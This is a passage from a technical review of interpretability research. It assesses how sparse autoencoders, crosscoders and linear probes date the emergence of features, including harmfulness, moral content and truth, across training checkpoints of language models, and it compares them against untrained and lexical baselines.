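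In the paper's examples, the explainer gave broad descriptions to features whose top passages shared a single active word. At step 0, a feature in layer 4 was active on the word "papers" in all three of its top passages. The explainer's description mentions academic papers, court documents, and tasks such as writing and research. In a model with all its weights re-randomised, another feature's top passages all had "Christian" as the active token, twice in the name Hans Christian Anderson. The explainer called it a feature for proper nouns and other nouns "often related to religion or technology". It could easily describe a random network's feature for the token "bomb" as "violence and weapons" in the same way.

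We would expect such features in an untrained model. Before the first block, each activation is a single token's vector, so a dictionary with one entry per token could reconstruct it perfectly with one active feature. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAE for the 6.9-billion-parameter model has several times that many entries, while the one for the 70-million-parameter model has only 32,768. This may partly explain why random models scored worse at the smallest size. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that each feature in a small dictionary has to cover more of the input and is therefore harder to describe.

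### Counting the tokens behind a feature

To measure how far a feature depends on particular words, Heap and colleagues took the passages on which it is most active and added up its activation on each distinct token. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the total, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 bits if the feature is active only on "bomb", and 2 bits if it divides its activation equally among "bomb", "poison", "grenade" and "rifle".

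This measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features depend more on context and meaning. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise with depth, and the features mostly continued to detect only one or a few tokens.

High entropy does not prove that a feature is abstract, however, because the noise control also had high entropy. Its features were active on many unrelated tokens, so there was no common pattern to describe. Entropy is more informative when combined with fuzzing scores. In the random models, the more tokens a feature covered, the lower its description scored. The trained model also had features that covered many tokens and still matched their descriptions, and these are the ones worth looking for at early checkpoints. Even these features could be simple,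 because a feature that responds to 20 different insults might only be detecting a list of words.

### Why random activations look sparse

SAEs are based on the idea of superposition, which is that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at a time. Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why random transformers seem to have this structure. Language may already have it and random layers may preserve it, or random layers may strengthen or even create it.

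The first hypothesis is easy to verify for a single matrix multiplication. Suppose an input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is sparse, the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same sparse $z$ is still there, with $WD$ as the new set of directions, so an SAE can find the features again.

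To test the second hypothesis, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data with known sparse features, along with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation, and passed both through a random two-layer network. An SAE needed far fewer active features to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise before they passed through the network. The difference was much smaller afterwards, which suggests that the random network makes almost any input look sparse. They leave open which effect dominates in a transformer.

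The noise control is some evidence that the labels come from the first effect. A network can produce sparse activations from noise, but those activations need not correspond to anything in the text, and the explainer produced no meaningful labels for them. Sensible labels seem to require that a word such as "bomb" has the same vector each time it appears. The control is an imperfect test because it used trained layers, while the toy experiment used random ones.

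### Tests that random models fail

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of the trained and step-0 versions of Pythia-1B. Explanation scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, much as Heap and colleagues had found. Tests with labelled concepts separated the two models better.

One was sparse probing, which used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a document's language or recognising a profession from a biography. For each task, the procedure picks the few features whose average activation differs most between the classes and fits a probe to only those features. The trained model's SAEs did significantly better. On the random model, the SAE features did about as well as individual entries of the residual stream, or worse, so the SAE had added little or nothing.

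A probe on the whole residual stream was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the random, untrained one. Most of the improvement over guessing was already present without training, which is unsurprising for topics and languages that a few words are enough to identify. Training still removed 10 of the 16 errors per 100 predictions, a 63% reduction.

The trained model also did better on a test of removing spurious correlations. The test fits a classifier to biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, deletes the features most associated with gender, and checks whether the classifier then recognises the professions better in a balanced set.

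The random model scored highest on targeted probe perturbation. This test deletes the features most relevant to one class, such as musical instruments among product reviews, and measures how much more this harms the probe for that class than the probes for the others. Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing models on this score, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. But a lower start leaves less room to fall, so it doesn't obviously explain a higher score. Single-token features may instead suit this test unusually well, since deleting a feature for "guitar" hurts the probe for musical instruments and hardly affects the one for electronics. If so, a model can separate concepts cleanly on this test without having learned them.

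Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which random models did clearly worse. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores distinguished well between trained and random one-layer transformers, which agrees with the larger gap for the smallest Pythia models. A 2024 study of transformers trained on chess games found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas sparse patterns in language tend to line up with meaning. A fork also depends on the positions of several pieces, so it can't be identified from any single move in the record. The closest equivalent for harmfulness would be harmful prompts in which every individual word is harmless.

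### Randomising the dictionary instead of the model

All of these experiments randomise the language model and then train an SAE on it normally, to test whether the model's training mattered. Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE, to test whether the SAE's training mattered. A feature can pass either test and fail the other.

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the directions that it adds up to rebuild the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines by restricting one of them:

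- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
- a frozen encoder, in which random weights decide what each feature responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives averages over three seeds for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active features per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The probing column gives the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best feature for each task. Causal editing measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without also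 changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The explanation score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

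"Match" is too strong, because the paper compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each metric (the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing), and no single baseline performs comparably on every metric. In the paper's own significance tests, the trained SAEs were ahead in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three seeds each. With the five best features instead of one, the trained SAE in the table reaches 0.849 and its best baseline reaches 0.797.

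It also matters whether the encoder or the decoder is random, because a feature's label and probing score depend only on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines. The two baselines with restricted decoders have fully trained encoders, so their good labels and probing scores are little evidence about random features. The relevant comparison is the baseline with a frozen encoder, which does worse. Its probing accuracy is 5 to 8 points below the trained SAE's across the three layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested. Only about 30% of its features get an explanation score above 0.7, though that is still many readable features for random projections of a trained model's activations.

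The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because training can still change its directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which lowers the maximum from 0.6 to about 0.31. Editing scores fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and probing scores from 0.659 to 0.637, which supports their broader point that these metrics depend little on the exact directions.

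Their synthetic experiment bears more directly on when features form. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. Instructions for building weapons are rare in ordinary web text, so an SAE could miss a feature for them even if the model had it. Failing to find a safety-related feature with an SAE at an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model had not yet learned it.

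### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A researcher who fits a separate SAE to each checkpoint has to match up the features afterwards, because feature 512 in one SAE has no connection with feature 512 in the next. SAEs are also sensitive to their random starting weights, so a feature may appear or vanish even if the model stays the same.

Crosscoders avoid the matching problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. In the version that Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use, the same text goes through every checkpoint $c$, and the crosscoder combines the resulting activations $x_c$ into a single list of feature strengths:

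$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation from the shared strengths:

$$\hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

Feature $i$ therefore has one strength on a given text but a different direction at each checkpoint. A penalty on long decoder vectors shortens the direction at checkpoints where the feature is of little use. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is the length of the later direction divided by the sum of both lengths. It is close to 0 for a feature specific to the earlier checkpoint, 0.5 for one shared equally, and close to 1 for a new feature.

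*Learning to Read Out* takes the same approach with dictionaries that span the checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. On Pythia-160M, it compares a shared dictionary with 32 separate SAEs of the same width. It computes explained variance on the activations it used to fit the dictionary, so those figures may overstate how well the dictionary fits.

Because the strengths are shared, a crosscoder can make a feature seem to have formed earlier than it did. Suppose the finished model has a real feature for weapons, active on "bomb", "poison", "grenade" and "rifle", and the other checkpoint in the crosscoder is step 0. The step-0 network has four unrelated random vectors for these words. But the feature's strength, which comes from the finished model, indicates when one of the four words is present, so the step-0 decoder can reduce its error by outputting the average of the four vectors. If each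 has length 1 and they are at right angles, the average has length 0.5 and accounts for a quarter of the squared length of each activation. The feature would then have a clearly non-zero decoder vector at step 0, although the untrained network has nothing that groups the words together. The penalty, or competing features for the individual words, might remove it.

Bayazit and colleagues add a measure that depends on the model's behaviour. They use sentence beginnings after which one verb form is right and another wrong, such as "is" and "are". To find a feature's effect at a checkpoint, one sets the feature to zero and measures how much the model's preference for the right form falls. They estimate this from gradients instead of deleting each feature in turn. With $\mathrm{IE}^c_i$ for the effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$, the relative indirect effect is

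$$\mathrm{RelIE}^c_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}^c_i|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}^{c'}_i|}$$

For Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, because accuracy on the verbs rises from near 50% at the first to above 90% at the third. Each crosscoder has 16,384 features and covers the middle layer at two or three of these checkpoints. The table shows some features from the crosscoder for the last three checkpoints, with labels that they assigned by hand.

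| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular tokens dominate early in training, and features for grammatical categories become more important later, even after accuracy has levelled off. Bayazit and colleagues found the same trend in OLMo 1B. In the multilingual model BLOOM 1B, features shared by several languages gradually replaced features for single languages.

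These shares show when a feature influences one task. The feature for prepositions has 0.99 of its effect at the end of training, but a probe could surely have recognised prepositions long before, since Zhang and Bowman's probes could read parts of speech even from a random network. The shares also don't show the size of the effect, because effects of 0.01 and 0.09 give the same shares as effects of 1 and 9. The "man" feature matters at 1 billion tokens, hardly at all at 4 billion and again at 286 billion, so its onset depends on whether the criterion requires the effect to continue without a break.

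The baseline here is an earlier checkpoint that has already had some training. At 128 million tokens, Pythia is about 60 steps into its run. Its accuracy is around 50%, so it is a reasonable stand-in for an untrained model's behaviour, but not for its features. The token detectors that dominate early closely resemble those Heap and colleagues found in random transformers, so some of them may date from initialisation. SAEs can find plenty of features in a random language model, although Bayazit and colleagues cite the chess study as a sign that SAEs struggle with random models. Adding step 0 to the crosscoder would help show which early features are new. The size of a feature's effect would be a better measure there than its share, since an untrained model has no real preference between "is" and "are" for a feature to influence.

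Korznikov and colleagues say their frozen baselines would also work for crosscoders, though they have not tried this. A crosscoder with a frozen encoder would show how often random combinations of activations from several checkpoints produce a feature that seems to emerge during training.

### Dating a safety-related feature

Suppose a researcher finds a feature labelled "requests for help with weapons" and reports that it appears at step 2,000. The label describes the passages on which the feature is most active, so a feature that only detects the word "bomb" could get the same label. To rule this out, the researcher can compare a history question that contains the word "bomb" with a request for help making a bomb that never uses the word. If the label is right, the feature should be active on the request but not on the history question. A single-token detector will be active only on the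 history question.

Choosing the best of many features can also inflate its score. Even if none of 16,384 features were related to the labels, the best could reach an AUROC of about 0.72 by chance on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Scoring the chosen feature on new prompts removes this advantage, but not the advantage of a feature for a word that really is more common in harmful prompts. To account for that, the researcher has to repeat the whole search on untrained models, fitting an SAE to each and selecting its best feature. This takes much more compute than refitting probes. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each SAE on Gemma 2 2B. At that rate, the 19 random networks that a Monte Carlo test needs to reach the 5% level would take about 228 hours for a single layer.

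Saying that the feature "appears" at step 2,000 also implies that it was missing earlier, but an SAE can miss a rare feature that the model has. A supervised probe on the earlier checkpoints, with the same prompts and its own untrained baseline, would help settle this. If the probe beats its baseline at step 1,000, the later date reflects when the SAE's dictionary captured the feature rather than when the model formed it.

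Testing the stronger claim that the model starts using the feature at step 2,000 requires an intervention. Early checkpoints neither refuse requests nor reliably follow them, so the test has to measure something simpler, such as the probability the model gives to a continuation that makes sense only if the request is dangerous, relative to another continuation. If the claim is true, deleting the feature at step 2,000 should lower that relative probability more than deleting other equally active features does, and deleting it at earlier checkpoints should have little effect.

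## When harmfulness, moral content and truth become detectable

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to date safety-related representations in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*. They fitted linear probes for five aspects of trustworthiness to 360 pretraining checkpoints of Amber. According to Reblitz-Richardson, they tracked only the probes' accuracy, and saw a phase of fitting followed by one of compression. More recent studies of harmfulness, moral content and truth report enough about their test sets and baselines for readers to work out how much each date depends on them.

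### Harmfulness in Olmo 3 7B

Maruyama and Pace describe their study as exploratory and published it as a forum post without peer review. They used 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from step 0 to the finished assistant. They took harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset sorted by type of harm, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. At each checkpoint they computed a difference-of-means direction for each of seven categories of harm. They always used layer 15 because it gave the highest AUROC on the finished assistant. They could therefore have missed a representation that formed first in another layer, or detected it late.

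When the test prompts come from the same two datasets, AUROC is about 0.9 at step 0 and stays near its maximum for most of training. The curves for the seven categories nearly coincide. Because the model has not seen any text at step 0, Maruyama and Pace suspected that the directions were detecting telltale words rather than concepts such as hate speech and financial crime. To test this, they kept the directions and changed the test prompts.

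| Test prompts | What still separates the classes | AUROC at step 0 or soon after |
|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | Words, phrasing, source | About 0.9 |
| Both classes reworded | Phrasing, punctuation, some words | 0.6–0.8 in some categories, near the maximum for violence and privacy |
| Other benchmarks | Words, phrasing, source | High at some checkpoints |
| Harmful content replaced, structure kept | The harmful words | About 0.5–0.7 |
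| Same, with the harmless side paraphrased | The harmful words and phrasing | High again |

The range of 0.5–0.7 comes from an earlier version of Maruyama and Pace's post. In the later version, they give no figure and describe the step-0 score as near chance, which understates the scores if some were close to 0.7.

To make the reworded set, a language model received all 1,000 training prompts in a category and rewrote the test prompts to ask for the same things in different words. It did the same for the harmless prompts. On an untrained network, a word absent from the training prompts gets a weight that depends only on its random vector, so removing the shared words should lower AUROC to about 0.5. AUROC fell only to 0.6–0.8, and for violence and privacy it hardly fell at all.

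The rewriting instructions may explain this. They ban the original nouns, verbs and common terminology, but not words like "how" or "you". The harmful prompts also had to keep the length and punctuation of the training set, while the harmless ones did not. If the harmful prompts are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, the question marks will remain after rewording, and a direction that gives them a positive weight will still work. A word-count classifier fitted to the original prompts and scored on the reworded ones would show how much of the signal is still in the text. If it reached 0.9 for violence, the text would be enough to explain the result without looking inside the network.

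The two versions of the post differ on violence and privacy. In the earlier version, Maruyama and Pace wrote that these categories recovered high scores sooner than the others and suggested that they might be easier for a model to capture. In the later version, they report that both categories score near the maximum at step 0, so they now suspect a shortcut. Someone who saw only the trained checkpoints could easily have accepted the first explanation.

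The other benchmarks are MaliciousInstruct, which is a separate collection of harmful instructions, and several sets of harmless prompts. Scores were again high at some early checkpoints. Maruyama and Pace argue that overlap between training and test words can't fully account for this, because the datasets are distinct. But different datasets of harmful requests can share much of their vocabulary, because requests about the same topic, such as stealing, tend to use the same words. A word-count classifier would again help show how much of the result shared vocabulary could explain.

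The matched pairs come from Wang and colleagues, and in them "bomb" becomes "bread". These pairs remove differences in phrasing but keep the noun that marks a prompt as harmful, so it is a little surprising that the step-0 score isn't higher. This is probably partly because AUROC compares every harmful prompt with every harmless one, not just with its own counterpart. Suppose the words that a pair shares add the same random amount to both scores, with a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, and the swapped word raises the harmful prompt's score by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful prompt then scores higher than its own counterpart 84% of the time, but higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt only 63% of the time. An AUROC of 0.6 at step 0 is therefore compatible with a fairly strong word signal. Comparing each prompt with its own counterpart would be a more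 sensitive test for both trained and untrained networks.

In the last test set, only the harmless prompts are paraphrased, so the two classes once more differ in phrasing and early checkpoints score high. The same paraphrasing made Wang and colleagues' probes far more accurate on harmless prompts. Since it also raises scores at checkpoints with very little training, that improvement need not come from a representation of harm.

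### Dating harmfulness from these curves

None of these test sets gives a clear onset. On the original prompts, any threshold up to about 0.9 puts the onset at step 0. On the matched pairs, AUROC rises fairly steadily, so the onset depends on the threshold. On the reworded prompts, AUROC jumps at around steps 80,000 and 200,000 and again at the changes of training stage. Maruyama and Pace do not settle what causes these jumps.

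The spacing of the checkpoints makes these jumps hard to locate. After step 10,000, the checkpoints are 10,000 steps (42 billion tokens) apart, and after step 100,000 they are 100,000 steps (420 billion tokens) apart. The last one from initial pretraining is step 900,000, but Reblitz-Richardson used checkpoints of the same model from that stage up to step 1,413,814. A jump between step 900,000 and the first midtraining checkpoint could therefore have happened anywhere in the last third of initial pretraining, about 2.2 trillion tokens, and the midtraining data may not have caused it.

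The date changes if the criterion is whether a direction also works at other checkpoints. Maruyama and Pace fixed the direction from one checkpoint and scored it on the others, using the original test prompts. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards also work at later checkpoints, including the assistant, and directions from the assistant start to work at around the same step. One could therefore say that a lasting direction for harmful prompts forms after about 340 billion tokens. But the direction from step 0, which does poorly on the other early checkpoints, also reaches a high AUROC late in training.

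One of their control experiments helps explain this. They randomly swapped "safe" and "unsafe" labels in the training data, computed a direction, and scored it on test prompts with the correct labels. Over 20 repetitions, the AUROC averaged 0.512, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but at late checkpoints individual directions scored far above or below 0.5. If all activations lay along a single line, every direction would rank nearly all the harmful prompts above the harmless ones, or nearly all below. Late activations seem to be closer to that extreme than early ones. A direction that transfers between checkpoints therefore has to score above the spread of arbitrary directions at the later checkpoint, not just above 0.5. Steering with these directions gives even later dates, because directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly make the model incoherent.

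Maruyama and Pace also compared the categories' directions. Those for drugs, financial crime, violence and non-violent crime form a cluster that excludes privacy, and this pattern is already visible at step 0. Some similarity follows from the method, because every direction starts from the mean of the harmless prompts. If the means of two harmful categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless mean, the three means form an equilateral triangle and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though the categories have no more in common with each other than with everyday instructions. Shared vocabulary and formatting can account for further similarity at step 0. Studies of how training organises types of harm should therefore measure change from the step-0 similarities rather than from zero.

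### Moral content in OLMo 2 1B

Reblitz-Richardson's checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B are much closer together, with one every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) up to step 36,000. The study uses four datasets of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible apart from the property of interest. The onsets below are based on the criterion of 0.70 accuracy averaged over the 16 layers. The lexical floors come from TF-IDF classifiers.

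| Dataset | Example of a difference | Lexical floor | Reported onset | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" / "terrible" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.976 |
| Compositional moral | "protect" / "humiliate" | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.709 | 0.769 |
| Syntax | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.717 | 0.774 |

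Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model learns morally loaded words first, then moral distinctions that depend on several words, and then syntax. But as the paper acknowledges, the probe reaches 0.70 sooner on tasks with higher lexical floors, where the words alone better predict the label.

The first two probes are still below their floors at their reported onsets, by 10 points for the standard moral dataset and by 1 point for sentiment. At step 1,000, counting words distinguishes betraying from greeting better than reading OLMo 2's activations does. These onsets show that something has become easier to read from the activations than it was at step 0, but the activations don't yet add any information beyond the words themselves.

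The standard moral probe scores only about 0.59 at step 0, far below its lexical floor, probably because the random layers obscure the loaded words and the probe has few examples to learn from. The lexical floor depends only on the dataset and the text classifier, whereas the step-0 score also depends on the architecture and on how well the probe fits, so either can be higher. When the probe's score rises from about 0.59 to 0.86, training has only made the loaded words as easy to read from the activations as from the text.

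### The onsets measured from the lexical floor

The published figures are detailed enough to roughly re-date the onsets. The table below gives the first checkpoint at which each probe could meet each of three other criteria. The second criterion is the 10-point lead over the floor that Reblitz-Richardson requires of the compositional probe, and the third is an error reduction of 0.5.

| Dataset | Above the floor | 10 points above the floor | Half the floor's errors avoided |
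|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 2,000 to 4,000 | Near the end, if at all | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| Sentiment | 3,000 or later | 3,000 or later | 3,000 or later |
| Compositional moral | 5,000 or earlier | 6,000 or later | Not at step 36,000 |
| Syntax | 6,000 or earlier | 6,000 or earlier | Not at step 36,000 |

The standard moral probe scores about 0.94 at step 4,000, so it passes its floor of 0.86 between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Beating that floor by 10 points would require an accuracy of 0.96, and Reblitz-Richardson gives two figures for step 36,000, 0.954 and 0.960. By this criterion, the first of the four properties to appear becomes the last. Measuring error reduction instead restores the original order, because a high floor leaves few errors to remove. If the criterion is only to pass the floor, the data don't settle the order, because the compositional and syntax probes may have passed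 theirs first.

These dates are also approximate because Reblitz-Richardson scores the two kinds of classifier differently. The TF-IDF classifier is cross-validated with both halves of a pair in the same fold, and any accuracy below 0.5 is reflected around 0.5, so 0.45 becomes 0.55. The probe is tested on a single split into training and test pairs, and its score is averaged over all layers, including those where the property is hard to read. Reflection can only raise the TF-IDF floor, and averaging can only put the probe's score below that of its best layer, so both make the re-dated onsets later than they would be with identical scoring.

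Small test sets add further uncertainty. The compositional probe's test set has 40 pairs, or 80 sentences, so an accuracy of 0.70 has a standard error of about 5 points. With four random seeds, which changed the split and the probe's starting weights, the onset came at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The reported onset of 5,000 is where the average of the four curves crosses 0.70. The other three datasets have only one seed each. For the standard moral dataset, the paper gives accuracies at step 1,000 that differ by about 3 points, probably because the probe's starting weights weren't fixed. All of this variation comes from the measurement, since every checkpoint belongs to one training run. A second run of OLMo 2 could shift the onsets further.

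Reblitz-Richardson also splits the standard moral dataset into six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and reports the best layer's accuracy for each. Authority reaches 100% first, at step 1,000, followed by care and fairness at step 2,000 and the other three at step 3,000. But each kind has only 16 test sentences, so one sentence changes accuracy by about 6 points, and Reblitz-Richardson rightly declines to interpret the order. The step-0 scores of 62.5% to 75% are about what chance would produce. If 16 layers classified 16 sentences by independent coin tosses, the best layer would average about 72% accuracy.

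### Transfer between types of sentence

The compositional dataset has a test that depends less on particular words. Its 200 pairs fall into four types, according to whether the moral value of the action depends on the motive, the target, the consequence, or the roles of the people involved. In this test, Reblitz-Richardson trains on three types and tests on the fourth. A word-count classifier scores 0.598. The probe scores 0.55 at step 0, 0.667 at step 2,000, 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000. It barely changes after that, and scores 0.848 on the fully trained model.

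This result is much stronger than the onset at step 5,000 because it includes both an untrained baseline and a lexical one, and the probe clearly beats them. It also suggests an earlier onset, since the transfer score passes the word-count classifier by step 2,000 and 0.70 by step 3,000, even though transfer should be harder than classifying sentences of a familiar type. The most likely explanation is that the reported onset uses the average over 16 layers, whereas the transfer scores appear to come from the best layer. In the fully trained model, layer 7 alone reaches 0.858 on familiar types. Averaging over layers may also partly explain why the compositional probe levels off at 0.77, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to a limit of either the 1-billion-parameter model or the probing method.

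If the compositional distinctions became detectable at about step 2,000, they would no longer clearly come after the morally loaded words, whose probe passes its own floor between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The claimed progression from words to combinations could still be right, but the evidence for it depends on a fixed threshold that isn't adjusted for how well the labels can be predicted from the words alone.

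Reblitz-Richardson argues that the model must be deriving moral value from context, because a probe that reads the identity of the distinguishing words couldn't transfer. The premise is right, but a probe could also transfer by using similarities between individual words. Trained token vectors place similar words close together, and many words on the immoral side are unpleasant in any context, such as "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty". A probe trained on "humiliate" could classify "guilty" correctly even if the model hadn't combined the word with its context. The dataset excludes 47 strongly loaded words, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Pairs such as "hungry" and "wealthy" are a better test, because the pleasant word belongs to the less generous act.

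The missing baseline is a probe on the checkpoint's own token vectors, averaged over the sentence before any layer processes them. If it also scored 0.82, word similarity would be enough to explain the transfer. Probes work best on layers 8 to 10, in the middle of the network, which suggests that the layers do contribute something. Comparing against this baseline would show how much they contribute and from which training step.

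### Noise as a measure of later change

Accuracy on the standard moral dataset hardly changes after step 4,000. To see whether the representation keeps developing, Reblitz-Richardson tracks the critical noise, the lowest level of added noise at which accuracy falls below 0.60. The results at first seemed to show substantial late change, with the average critical noise across layers falling from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Late layers also tolerated 14.7 times as much noise as early ones at step 10,000.

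Most of this came from the size of the activations. A typical entry is about 0.13 in the early layers and about 1.0 in the late ones, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 is nearly eight times the size of the signal in an early layer and about the same size as the signal in a late one. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size at each checkpoint and refitted the probes, the average critical noise went from 13.8 to 15.0 over the same steps, and the ratio of late to early layers stayed at about 2. On the compositional dataset, critical noise had fallen from 6.6 to 1.8 before rescaling, but rose slightly after it, from 4.1 to 5.9.

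Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the unscaled measure is still safe for comparing the same layer at different checkpoints. This seems inconsistent with the result, because rescaling removed a trend over time as well as a difference between layers. The size of a layer's activations must have changed during training, so comparisons between checkpoints need rescaling too. The study also uses the unscaled measure to compare models fine-tuned by similar amounts from the same checkpoint, where it is safer.

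Reblitz-Richardson also intervened on the activations of Olmo 3 7B to test whether the moral information affects the model's output. The average effect was 0.01 at step 0, 7.84 at step 705,000 and 7.95 at the end of the initial stage. The effect at step 0 is near zero because a random network has no moral preferences to disturb, which gives this method an advantage over probing. But with only three checkpoints, the experiment can't show when in the first 3 trillion tokens the effect appeared, and Reblitz-Richardson describes it as uncontrolled and exploratory.

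### Truth

Maruyama and Pace tried their method on truth as a contrast to harmfulness, using statements about cities. Here AUROC did not start near its maximum but rose during pretraining. They suspect that the difference lies in the datasets more than in the concepts. This seems right, because a true statement and a false one can easily consist of the same words. Take four short statements that pair a country with a capital:

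- "France, Paris" (true)
- "Italy, Rome" (true)
- "France, Rome" (false)
- "Italy, Paris" (false)

As with the prompts about diseases and cures, word counts can't separate the two classes.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial training set built around this property. Each sequence contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that detects an error in the first half can therefore stop predicting the correct attribute in the second.

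Ravfogel and colleagues propose that training on ordinary text also encourages this, because false statements tend to occur together. In a set of annotated news articles, 2.1% of the events with a definite status were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as if the errors were independent.

With a large number of possible attributes, knowing whether a sequence is true lowers the model's average loss on the last token by

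$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$, the value in the main experiment. Training therefore rewards the model only weakly for representing truth in that experiment.

The probe has to tell true sequences from false ones by reading the activation at the second subject. That subject is chosen at random, independently of whether the sequence is true, so its token vector contains no information about truth, and a classifier trained on it can do no better than 50% accuracy on a balanced test set. Averaging the vectors of the first subject and its attribute wouldn't help a linear probe either, because every subject and every attribute appears equally often in true and false sequences. Chance is therefore the right baseline for truth, which doesn't have the problem that makes it so hard to date when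 harmfulness becomes detectable.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer learned in two phases. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, and then gave the right answer with near certainty even in false sequences, where the right answer was usually not what came next. Truth abruptly became linearly readable after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model became less confident in its answers on false sequences. Because the probe result and the model's behaviour changed together, this is much better evidence of an onset than a probe score alone.

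The mechanism depends on normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard length. During training, a subject and its correct attribute acquire vectors that point in roughly opposite directions, so they cancel when attention averages them. For example, suppose the activation has two numbers. The first is always 1, and the second is the average of the first subject's value and its attribute's value. France and Rome each have a value of 2, while Italy and Paris each have a value of −2.

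| Start of the sequence | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris (true) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Italy, Rome (true) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| France, Rome (false) | (1, 2) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| Italy, Paris (false) | (1, −2) | (0.45, −0.89) |

Before normalisation, the true sequences lie exactly between the false ones, so no linear probe can separate them. After normalisation, a threshold of 0.7 on the first number separates them. An untrained network has the same normalisation step, but its random vectors for France and Paris are not expected to cancel, so the step does not help a probe separate true sequences from false ones.

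Even in this setting, the onset depends on the training data and not just the architecture. It comes later as $\rho$ rises, which makes sense because false sequences become rarer and detecting them helps the model less. Truth still becomes readable at $\rho = 0.999$, but if every training sequence is true, the fully trainable model never learns to represent it.

### From the artificial task to Pythia

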